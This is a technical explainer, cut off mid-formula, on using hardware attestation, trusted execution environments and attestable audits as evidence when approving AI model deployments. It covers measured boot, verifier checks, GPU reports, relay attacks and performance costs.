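# Hardware attestation as an input to approving AI deployments

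## What hardware attestation is and what an approval decision needs from it

Hardware attestation lets a computer give evidence about itself to people who cannot inspect it. A key inside one of the computer's chips signs a short report of the computer's loaded software and settings, and anyone who trusts the chip's maker can check that report remotely. One ordinary use is keeping tampered laptops off company networks. More recently, researchers and AI companies have used attestation to support claims about AI models, including claims that matter when deciding whether to approve a model for deployment.

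Suppose a developer has trained a model and wants to offer it to the public on machines rented from a cloud operator. An independent auditor has to test the model first, and a public authority has a say in whether the release goes ahead. None of the four fully trusts the others. The developer worries that the auditor or the cloud operator might copy the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and cost a great deal to produce. The auditor worries that its test questions will end up in the developer's training data, which would make a good score mean little. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) describe this problem as one of "mutual privacy" in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. The authority did not watch the testing and has to rely on what the others report. The cloud operator could in principle read whatever passes through its machines,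 or run something other than what its customer ordered, and it has no easy way to show that it did neither.

Anyone who is to approve the release needs answers to these questions:

- Which model is this, exactly?
- What tests did it go through?
- What was the result?
- Which safeguards (filters on its answers, for example) will run with it?
- On whose machines will it run?

The answers can be wrong for ordinary reasons. A developer might submit one version for testing and ship a slightly later one, or switch off a filter because it slows the service down.

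Something close to this arrangement has already taken place. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside bodies had tested one of Google's proprietary models without seeing its weights and without Google seeing their test prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. Google was both the developer and the cloud operator. The auditor, a non-profit AI evaluation institute called AVERI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had processed before, taken from a reserve kept by the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a public body, used its own private set of prompts on harmful content in Singapore's context. The tests ran inside a protected area of a Google machine, where code could run only after both sides had approved it.

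The non-profit OpenMined supplied the software for this. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried the same idea in 2024, but with a public model and public data, so neither side had secrets to protect. The 2026 pilot involved real secrets, but it was still a test and not a decision about release. Google also had an unusually strong position in the pilot because its own services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust the other parties had to place in Google.

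### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 64 characters in its usual notation. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. If the function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. Two parties can therefore check whether they hold the same model, even one of hundreds of gigabytes, by comparing hashes. The hash that identifies one exact set of weights is called a model digest.

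A digest carries no information about what the model does. The digests of a harmless model and a dangerous one look equally random, and one more training step changes a model's digest as much as replacing the model would.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a piece of data and that nobody has altered the data since. The signed statement may still be false. The signer makes signatures with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check them. A public key is just a long number, so the reader needs a reason to connect it with a person or device. A certificate is a statement, signed by someone the reader already trusts, that the key belongs to that person or device.

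For chips, the trusted party is the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues describe how it burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory; the chip derives its private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates for the corresponding public key. Several intermediate keys usually link a chip's report to the manufacturer's root key, the signing key on which trust in all its chips depends. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to certify chips, the attestation no longer provides assurance.

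### Trusted execution environments and measurements

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators. The program's data stay encrypted in memory, and the chip decrypts them only to work on them. A virtual machine, the self-contained software computer that cloud customers commonly rent, is called a confidential virtual machine when the whole of it runs inside a TEE. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

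Isolation alone does little for a remote customer. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* (Bursell, 2025), a talk by the director of the industry consortium for this technology, illustrates this with an example. Bursell asks Phil, whom he does not trust, to run a program inside a TEE, and Phil reports that he has done so. But Phil might be lying, and if Bursell could rely on Phil's word, he would not have needed the TEE.

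Attestation replaces Phil's word with measurements. Each measurement is a hash of firmware, software or data, which the hardware records when it loads the item. The chip then signs a report of these measurements. According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud operator could then swap the program or read the data unnoticed only if the chip manufacturer colluded with it.

That holds only if the measured software is sound. The same paper gives the example of a machine with remote login left open. Its report would be valid, but an administrator could change the code after the chip had signed it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) claims only that, once the checks pass, the recipient has evidence that the remote system *launched* with the approved software in a genuine TEE. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the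 standards body behind much of this technology, points out that a software hash is also meaningful only when it can be traced to something real, such as an audit or published code.

### The 2020 report on verifiable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report that grew out of an April 2019 workshop, included an early and influential proposal to use this machinery to check AI developers' promises. AI companies had by then published many ethics principles, but outsiders could not tell whether the companies kept to them. The report called on developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument. That evidence could come from institutions (through outside audits, for instance), software and hardware.

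The 2020 report classed remote attestation as a hardware mechanism. It might, for example, assure a cloud customer that a service was not secretly running a less powerful model than advertised. TEEs then existed only on standard processors, while machine learning was moving to specialised chips, so the report urged industry and academia to develop security features for those chips. NVIDIA has since built a TEE into its H100 accelerator, the chip used in the Google pilot. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it the most relevant TEE for AI governance because it sits on the accelerator itself, but still lists governance-grade use of TEEs on such chips as needing research and development.

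The 2020 report also cautions in a footnote that not every important claim can be verified, and this applies to much of what an approver wants to know.

### Who reports, who checks and who relies on the check

The common vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it in 2023 as RFC 9334, an informational document. It defines roles that people, companies or machines can fill.

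The machine that produces the signed report is the "Attester", and its report is "Evidence". A verifier checks the report's signatures and compares its measurements with reference values, which are the measurements that approved software or firmware should produce. It also uses endorsements, in which the manufacturer vouches that the device can measure and sign correctly. The verifier then issues an attestation result, which a relying party uses to decide, for example, whether to admit a device or hand over data.

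In the running example, the attesting device is the rented cloud machine, and the chip maker endorses it. Reference values would come from whoever built the software, or from an auditor who has rebuilt it from source. The relying party could be the public authority, or a service that holds the key to an encrypted copy of the model. The RFC includes releasing a model or its key after a successful attestation among its use cases. The choice of verifier is less obvious, because the chip maker, the cloud operator and the auditor are all candidates, and the architecture lets one entity hold several roles.

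RFC 9334 describes two separate appraisals. The verifier checks whether the evidence is genuine and acceptable under its policy, and the relying party then decides, under its own policy, whether the verifier's result is enough for its purpose. Firmware that is one version out of date might be acceptable for a private trial but not for a public release. The RFC compares one version of the procedure to using a passport. An agency checks the applicant's documents and issues the passport, and the immigration desk then applies its own rules to the person who presents it. The RFC similarly distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, from trust, which is a choice someone makes about that system.

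### Evidence, judgement and decision

People use the word "attestation" loosely, as Bursell remarks. The UK government's call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, uses it for evidence that systems are running approved configurations. RAND's security guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, applies it to assurances about a model's performance, fairness and robustness, and to documents that record the model's approved use. A file labeled "attestation" might therefore contain a list of hashes signed by a chip or a fairness review signed by a manager.

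An approval process has to distinguish evidence, judgements and the decision. *Evidence* is the machine's report. A *judgement* is a signed statement by an attestor, a person or body whose statement counts towards approval. The *decision* is the result of applying the approval rule, the stated condition for deployment, to the attestors' judgements.

Suppose a release needs signatures from two of three attestors: the developer, the auditor and the public authority. The machine's report contains a model digest and the measurement of the test software. The auditor reads the test results and signs a statement that the model with this digest is fit for public use behind a named filter. The developer also signs, but the authority refuses because it thinks the tests are too easy. The release is still approved because two attestors signed. Nothing was wrong with the evidence; the authority objected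 to the judgement that the model was fit. If that outcome seems wrong, the rule has to change, because better chips would not have prevented it.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, makes a similar separation for AI agents between evidence that the platform is genuine and evidence that someone authorised an action, because neither establishes the other. In a small experiment, Sokolov changed the digest that stood for the model but left the authorisation record in order, and the platform check failed as it should. The security chip was a software emulation, so the experiment demonstrates the procedure but not its strength against attack. The check matters to an approver because a machine could be running a different model even when all the right signatures are on file.

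Judgement also covers much more than any measurement. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors of leading AI companies to examine governance records, training processes and the companies' internal use of their models, and to interview staff. They define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level. They also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. Comparing hashes would reveal a change in any measured component, but someone would still have to judge whether it mattered.

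### Which of the approver's questions a hardware report can address

A hardware report can identify exactly *which model* is running, provided that the machine measures the weights. Sokolov notes that this takes an engineering commitment that not all deployments make; many reports cover only the boot software. Availability is another limit. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that Vertex AI and Bedrock, the main AI model services of Google's and Amazon's clouds, do not offer TEE-protected inference to customers who call models through them.

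A report can address *what tests* and *what result* by tying a particular test program to its inputs and outputs, so that nobody can later substitute a better score. It doesn't show whether the questions were hard enough or the score good enough, which is for the auditor to judge.

Attestation can likewise show that a *safeguard* ran without showing that it works well. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent together with a published safety filter inside a TEE, which signed a report for each answer. When they altered a line of the filter's code, verification failed in all ten trials, so the method reliably showed that the filter had run. But the content filter in their tests, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe material, and a dishonest developer could study the public filter and learn to get round it.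 The paper therefore warns against advertising such a proof as proof of safety.

Attestation only partly establishes *whose machines* are in use. A report can establish that a chip is genuine and who made it, and some arrangements let customers check a serial number. The cloud operator knows from its own supply chain whether the machine is in the expected data centre, but the Trusted Computing Group observes that customers have little visibility into that supply chain. Location matters because someone with physical possession of a device can attack it in ways that a remote intruder cannot. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may for this reason accept devices on its owner's premises and refuse those that belong to others. Researchers have suggested using the H100's TEE to attest location too, but an approver who needs to know where the machines are will mostly have to rely on the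 operator's records or send an inspector.

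## How a machine produces evidence and how a verifier checks it

Suppose the developer has rented a machine with an AMD processor, and the public authority wants to use its own verifier to find out what that machine has loaded. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes each step from switching on such a machine to reaching a verdict. Other makers' designs differ from AMD's mostly in names and details.

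### From power-on to a signed report

AMD's server processors contain a much smaller processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware. It signs attestation evidence with a key derived by a one-way function from the chip's firmware versions and its factory-set secrets, which no software is supposed to be able to read. Each chip therefore has a different key, which changes whenever its firmware version changes. Someone who learned the key for an old version could not work out the key for a newer one without the factory-set secrets.

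The machine then loads its software in stages: firmware, the operating system's kernel, and eventually the application. Many machines use *secure boot*, in which each stage checks the next one's signature and halts if the signature is bad. *Measured boot* keeps a record instead. Each stage hashes the next before starting it and adds the hash to a measurement register, a small store that software can add to but cannot overwrite. The update rule is

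$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, d)$$

where $R$ is the register, $d$ is the digest (hash) of the new item, $\|$ means joining the two end to end, and $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-384.

In a toy version, every digest is a three-digit number, and $H$ divides the joined six-digit number by 997 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 000. After the firmware it holds 412. The kernel's digest is 087, so the next value is the remainder of 412087, which is 326. The third item is a configuration file that switches the model's output filter on or off.

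| Item loaded | Item's digest | Register, filter on | Register, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 087 | 326 | 326 |
| Configuration file | 655 (on) or 871 (off) | 636 | 852 |
| Application | 230 | 144 | 792 |

The application is the same in both runs, but the final values differ because each step includes the result of the one before. If a verifier expects 144 and receives 792, something has changed, but the value alone doesn't show what. Machines therefore usually also send a log of the items they loaded. The verifier recomputes the register from the log. If the result matches the signed value, the log is trustworthy, and the verifier can use it to find the line that differs from what it expected.

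An attacker could easily defeat the toy function by loading one more item with the digest 759, which would bring the second register back to 144 and hide the change. Nobody knows a practical way to find such an item with SHA-384.

AMD applies the same idea to pages of memory. For each page of the new virtual machine, the Secure Processor hashes together the current digest, a hash of the page's contents, its address, its type and its access permissions. The result becomes the new digest, so loading the same pages in a different order gives a different final digest. In a typical launch, the final digest covers the virtual machine's firmware, kernel, initial file system, kernel command line and starting processor state. It does not cover anything loaded later, such as files on a mounted disk or code fetched over the network.

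In the toy example, the verifier could see the filter setting only because someone had put the configuration file on the list of things to measure. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks leaving something off that list may be the most likely way for such systems to fail. She cites a security audit of WhatsApp's private AI service, in which the firm Trail of Bits stressed incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. One remedy, used by the private AI provider Tinfoil, is to commit to the configuration file in the measured command line. A small boot program then enforces what the file requires.

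A running virtual machine can request a report from the Secure Processor. The report is about a kilobyte long and contains the launch measurement, the firmware versions, usually a chip identifier, and settings such as whether debugging is off. It also has a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill with any data. The signature covers all of these fields.

### The verifier's checks

A report's signature stays valid even if the operator has since loaded something else, so the verifier first sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before. The virtual machine puts the nonce in the 64-byte field before requesting the signature. An old report fails the check because it lacks the new nonce.

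How long a report counts as fresh is a policy choice. *Remote Attestation*, the AI company Cohere's documentation for an encrypted service, describes two arrangements. On AMD machines, the customer's own software sends a new nonce each time it fetches the service's encryption key. On Intel machines, a service run by Intel sends the challenge and issues a signed token that remains valid for a few minutes. The customer has less to check with Intel's token but accepts that it describes the machine as it was a few minutes ago.

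Next the verifier checks the chain of certificates behind the signature. It reads the chip identifier and firmware versions from the report and downloads the matching certificate from AMD. AMD signs that certificate with an intermediate key specific to the processor family, and signs the intermediate key's certificate with its root key. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own copy of the root certificate, because someone who controls the network could otherwise substitute a false one. The verifier also checks AMD's list of revoked certificates.

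Cloud companies that do not want to reveal which chip a customer is using can have reports signed with a different kind of AMD key, whose certificates leave out the chip identifier. These reports still show that the hardware is genuine, but they are less useful to the authority for determining whose machine it is.

After verifying the signature, the verifier compares the launch measurement with its reference value. Someone must calculate that value in advance from the firmware, kernel and other launch components, and free tools can do this. The calculation works only if the software builds identically every time, because a different timestamp in one file is enough to change the measurement. If it does, the auditor can confirm the value, so the authority need not rely on the developer for it. Cohere says its own software is open and reproducible for this reason.

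AMD's Secure Processor can also make the comparison before the software runs. The customer signs a statement of the expected measurement and gives it to the cloud operator, and the processor does not complete the launch if the actual measurement differs. The report then includes a hash of the signer's key, so a verifier can accept any launch whose statement was signed with an approved key instead of keeping a list of every acceptable measurement. In the running example, the auditor could be the signer.

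The verifier separately checks the firmware version against a minimum it sets, because genuine hardware can run firmware with a known flaw. AMD's reports give both the version now running and the version used to derive the signing key. Verifiers apply their minimum to the second, which can lag behind the first after an update while AMD prepares new certificates. The most recent report format also lists which fixes for known vulnerabilities were active at launch and which are active now. Gloria Z argues that deployments on older firmware should count as insecure as soon as a patch appears. Under that policy, a deployment can start to count as insecure even if nothing about it has changed.

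The verifier issues its result only after completing all these checks, including the one on the debugging setting. If it stopped after checking the signature, it would accept a genuine report that the machine was running the wrong software.

### Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and AWS Nitro

In Intel's TDX, one register, MRTD, holds the measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents, and four others, RTMR0 to RTMR3, follow the update rule as later stages load. An AMD report has a single launch measurement, so operators who want to record later stages usually add a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in many computers, with its own registers. Cohere checks both kinds of record on its AMD machines. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines that run beside a customer's ordinary one. Amazon's own hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual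 ones, measures them.

| | What the hardware or hypervisor measures | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | Initial contents (MRTD); later stages (RTMR0–3) | A signing program in a separate protected area of the same machine, with a key that Intel has certified |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Initial memory pages and processor state, in one launch measurement | The AMD Secure Processor, with a key that AMD has certified |
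| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The enclave's image, kernel and application, plus optional details such as the parent machine's identity and access role | Amazon's Nitro hypervisor, with a key that Amazon has certified |

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the Intel procedure. The virtual machine obtains an unsigned report from Intel's TDX software on the host and passes it to the signing program, which returns a signed "quote". For an approver, the main difference between the Intel, AMD and Nitro systems is who signs the evidence. A customer who rents an Intel or AMD machine relies on a signature from a company other than the cloud operator. With Nitro, Amazon is both the operator and the signer, so the signature provides no independent check on Amazon.

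### Why the GPU needs its own report

None of these processors measures the GPU, the accelerator chip that runs most of the model's computation. A GPU has its own memory, firmware and boot sequence. If the operator has left the GPU's confidential mode off, the weights and the users' prompts are unprotected in its memory, even if the CPU's report passes verification.

NVIDIA's GPUs therefore produce a second report in much the same way. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's design, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a signing key, and a chain of five certificates links that key to NVIDIA's root. The verifier sends a nonce, checks the chain and queries an online NVIDIA service to see whether any certificate has been revoked. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's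 signed lists of expected measurements for those versions, and compares the reported measurements with them entry by entry.

A match shows that the GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA released. The report identifies the firmware and driver but not the model, so a digest of the weights has to come from the measured CPU program that loads them.

### Joining the two reports to one machine

A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report can come from different machines. Suppose the cloud operator wants to copy the developer's weights. It runs the developer's confidential virtual machine on machine A, whose GPU has confidential mode switched off, and keeps an unmodified GPU in confidential mode on machine B. When the verifier's challenge arrives, the operator collects the CPU report from A and the GPU report from B. Both reports contain the fresh nonce and have valid signatures, and every measurement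 matches, so the weights go to A, where the operator can copy them from the GPU.

The usual defence uses the 64-byte field. A boot program inside the confidential virtual machine opens an encrypted session with the attached GPU, obtains the GPU's report itself, and puts that report or a hash of it into the CPU's report before the CPU signs. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes this nesting for Intel machines, and Tinfoil's boot program does something similar. The operator can no longer swap in B's report from outside. This protection works only if the CPU's measurement covers the boot program and the boot program makes sure that the GPU at the other end of its session is the one that signed the GPU report.

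Verification services can also check CPU and GPU evidence together. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes an attestation service that receives the evidence for both, compares it with its reference values and can pass parts of it to NVIDIA or Intel for checking. Sending both reports to one service does not by itself show that they came from the same machine.

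The same trick, known as a relay attack, works against other pairs of evidence. A user may check a report from the genuine service while connected to a machine the attacker controls. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes how this machine can read the request, forward it to the real service and return the expected answer, so the user notices nothing. The remedy is to put a hash of the connection's public key into the signed report and keep the private key inside the confidential virtual machine.

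Two recent designs test directly whether evidence comes from one machine. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), the protected program that receives the challenge and the one that helps to gather the evidence each derive a key from the machine they run on. One encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other tries to decrypt it. Decryption fails if an attacker has passed the request to another machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) ties a confidential virtual machine's report to evidence from the physical computer's security chip, so that both must come from the same chassis. The aim is to show that the machine is in a trusted data centre, where physical tampering is less likely. The design covers CPU evidence but does not extend to GPUs.

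### Models spread over many GPUs

Large models do not fit on one GPU. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs about 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone. An NVIDIA B200 has 183 usable gigabytes, so the weights would need at least six of them.

Protection for such groups of GPUs is new. On NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the standard confidential mode allows one GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA added a second mode that assigns eight GPUs and the switches between them to one confidential virtual machine and allows all of them to be attested, but traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, is unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, has encryption hardware for NVLink, but NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes still listed its confidential mode for single GPUs only. By July 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*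 described support for up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink.

How much speed this costs depends heavily on the software:

| Measured by | Hardware and task | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, 8-billion-parameter model | 35–63% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 34–39% lower throughput |
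| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, 72-billion-parameter model, patched software | Mostly about 1%; 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, 229-billion-parameter model, patched software | About 3% with long answers, 14% with short ones |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | Steps 11–13% longer; 24% with 8-bit numbers |
| NVIDIA | B300s, 397-billion-parameter model | 1–7.5% lower throughput |

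The most detailed figures come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran each task twice on the same server, with confidential mode on and off, and found that calculation on the GPU itself hardly slows down. The slowdown occurs when data or commands cross between chips. Each command from CPU to GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and a model can need nearly two hundred commands for each step of text generation. Standard software also copies each new token (a word or part of a word) back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next. In confidential mode the GPU has to wait for that copy, which causes most of the 34–39% loss. Moving the copying to a background process almost removes that loss, but as of June 2026 the common serving programs did not include this change.

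Encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. It slows their NVLink connections by roughly 10 to 18%, and the effect on the whole task depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. They exchange the most while reading a prompt, so tasks with short answers slow down more than tasks with long ones. An audit made up of long questions with one-word answers would see some of the largest slowdowns.

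Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and NVIDIA sells the chips, so both have an interest in reporting small performance losses. NVIDIA's announcement advertises 98% of normal performance, although only two of the fourteen throughput figures in its table reach that level. The larger losses in *ENCLAVEX* come from an older chip, a small model and different software. They are in line with what Asad and Grunseid measured before patching. This suggests that small losses are achievable, but that a developer who simply switches the feature on may well lose a third of the machine's output, which is a strong reason to leave it off.

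Attestation takes little time. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds for a joint CPU and GPU check over 100 runs. Their verifier ran on the same machine, with Intel's certificates already stored there, and they skipped one step of Intel's verification and some of the GPU's measurements because their tools did not yet support them. A full check over a network would take longer, but a service typically needs one only at startup.

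There are no comparable figures for a model split across several servers. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks the direct transfers that GPUs in different servers normally use, so data must go from the GPU to its server's CPU, then to the other server's CPU and on to its GPU, with encryption along the way. They did not measure the effect of this detour. Each server would also produce its own pair of reports, and the verifier would need evidence that the servers that produced them are the ones working together.

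A newer standard, TDISP, would avoid the detour by letting a confidential virtual machine include a GPU or network card directly. The CPU and GPU must both support it, though, and the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid tested did not. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, is meant to extend protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin as supporting confidential computing, and VentureBeat reports that the 72-GPU Rubin system encrypts every connection inside the rack.

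## What an attested test can show about a model

When a machine starts, its report covers only the software it has loaded. A report about a test must also cover the model, the questions and the score, which arrive later. Engineers handle this by making the test program part of the measured software. After startup, the program receives the model and the questions, hashes them, runs the test and hashes the result. It then combines these hashes into one value:

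$$s = H(h_M \,\|\, h_C \,\|\, h_D \,\|\, h_R \,\|\, n)$$

Here $h_M$ is the model digest, $h_C$ and $h_D$ are the hashes of the test code and the test data, $h_R$ is the hash of the result, and $n$ is a nonce. The program puts $s$ into the report field that software can fill, and the chip signs $s$ together with the program's measurement.

If the developer later claims a score of 61% when the real one was 51%, anyone who has the other values can recompute $s$ with the claimed score, see that the result does not match the signed value and reject the claim. The program's measurement matters just as much, because the chip would sign any score that a rigged program wrote into the field.

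The developer and the auditor each encrypt what they send so that only the TEE can decrypt it. The published statement contains hashes and a score, so it reveals neither the weights nor the questions.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists audits that outsiders can verify among the field's unsolved problems. The most complete design for such an audit is in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025). It has three protocols, which prepare the model, audit it and connect a user's session to the audited model.

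### Preparing, auditing and using the model

The optional preparation protocol makes a smaller copy of the model for machines that cannot hold the original. It does this by *quantising* the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the size to about a quarter.

A TEE starts from a published software image, creates a pair of encryption keys and obtains a signed report that contains the public key. The developer checks the report, encrypts the weights with that key and uploads them. Inside the TEE, the program decrypts the weights, quantises them and hashes both versions. It encrypts the quantised copy, sends it back to the developer and publishes a signed statement that links the two hashes. The statement goes into a transparency log, a public, append-only record in which any later change can be detected.

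For the audit, a fresh TEE starts and publishes its key in the same way. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions, which the auditor has already agreed with the public authority. The developer cannot inspect the auditor's code, so it cannot directly check whether the code would try to steal the weights. The program therefore runs the code in a sandbox, which has no access to the rest of the system, and releases only a single aggregated result. This limit provides much of the protection for the weights, because code that could return text of any length could return the weights piece by piece, while a percentage has room for only a few digits. The program then publishes the result and a signed statement, and the TEE shuts down.

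The paper's text describes a signed statement that binds the model, the test and the result together, but in its pseudocode the statement contains only the hashes of the model and the test, and the program publishes the result separately without a signature. If a system were built exactly as listed, someone could attach a different score to a genuine attestation. Adding a hash of the result to the signed statement, as in the formula above, prevents this.

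The last protocol is for users. The TEE that runs the public service first downloads the earlier statements from the log and includes them in its own report. The developer then loads the model, and the program hashes it and stops if the digest is not the expected one, so a model altered after its audit would not start. The user checks the report, sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed statement that links the model digest, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. A user who received a harmful answer could show that statement to the authority as evidence that the audit had missed something. Each session runs in a new virtual machine with empty memory, so that no trace of one user's prompts reaches the next user.

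### What the prototype measured and what it cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves and ran a 4-bit quantised version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of them toxic). For comparison, they ran the same tests on two machines without an enclave and on an ordinary GPU with 16-bit weights.

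| | Enclave, 4 cores | Plain CPU, 4 cores | Plain CPU, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

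The paper's introduction gives the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of a plain CPU and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The first figure is right ($5.80 against $2.61), but the second is the ratio of the plain CPU's cost to the GPU's ($2.61 against $0.12). The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

Nearly all of that overhead comes from running a language model on a CPU. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than the plain machine. It cost twice as much per hour because Nitro takes the enclave's cores from a larger machine, which must also keep some cores. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on GPUs with a TEE to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Asad and Grunseid later found that even unpatched software lost less than 40% of its speed on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which suggests that this estimate was cautious.

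The accuracy gap between the enclave and the GPU has little to do with the enclave. Some of the small model's replies could not be read as A, B, C or D, and excluding them raises its accuracy to 57.4%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to the lower precision and to a difference in how much text the model could take in at once.

The scores of the three CPU runs are more worrying for an approver. All three used the same 4-bit model, yet accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%, because the model picks its words partly at random. With 500 questions, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. If the authority had set a pass mark of 50%, the model would have passed in the enclave and failed on the eight-core machine, and a valid signature could have accompanied either result. A developer who could repeat the test and publish only the best run would gain several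 points without improving the model. The approval rule therefore has to fix the number of runs in advance. The log could help enforce this, because the audit program publishes its first report before it receives the model, so a run that started but never produced a score would still appear in the log.

### Attesting data and training as well as tests

Besides a model's score, an authority may want to know whether the training data represented men and women equally, or whether the developer trained the model on the data it named. Developers often publish such facts in *model cards* and *datasheets*, which are short documents about a model or a dataset, and readers have to trust that they are accurate.

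Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, proposed running the relevant calculation inside a TEE and attaching the signed result to the card. Their system produces these kinds of statement:

- a dataset has a certain distribution of some attribute, such as sex;
- a model came from training a given architecture on a given dataset with given settings;
- a model achieved a certain result on a given test set;
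- a model produced a particular answer to a particular input.

The statements identify datasets only by their hashes. Laminator relies on outside certifiers to establish where the data came from or whether a test set is good. A recognised body might certify that the dataset with a given hash is a sound fairness test, and a reader would combine that certificate with the machine's statement.

Laminator uses Intel SGX, an older type of TEE that protects a single program and has no access to a GPU, so Duddu and colleagues could test it only on small classifiers of census records, faces and film reviews. *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, a set of slides by Asokan, one of Laminator's designers, reports that attestation added 0.36–2.05% to the running time for data distributions and at most 0.35% for training and evaluation. Attesting each answer separately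 added 39% to 3,955%, because these small models answer much faster than the hardware can produce a report. Attesting a signing key once and using it to sign each answer reduced the overhead to between 0.17% and 1.17%.

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, extends the idea to language models. It uses a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100 and includes the GPU's report in each statement. It also adds statements about preparing data, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), quantising and whole chat sessions.

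Their main technical problem was the size of the datasets. A language model's training data can exceed 800 gigabytes, so they usually stay on a disk outside the TEE, and the program reads records in random order as it needs them. If the program hashed the whole dataset at the start, the machine's operator could still alter a record before the program read it again for training. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment of use. An ordinary running hash would depend on the random order, so it uses a *multiset hash*, which gives the same value in any order. When the program reads every record once, the value is

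$$\text{MSH} = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q$$

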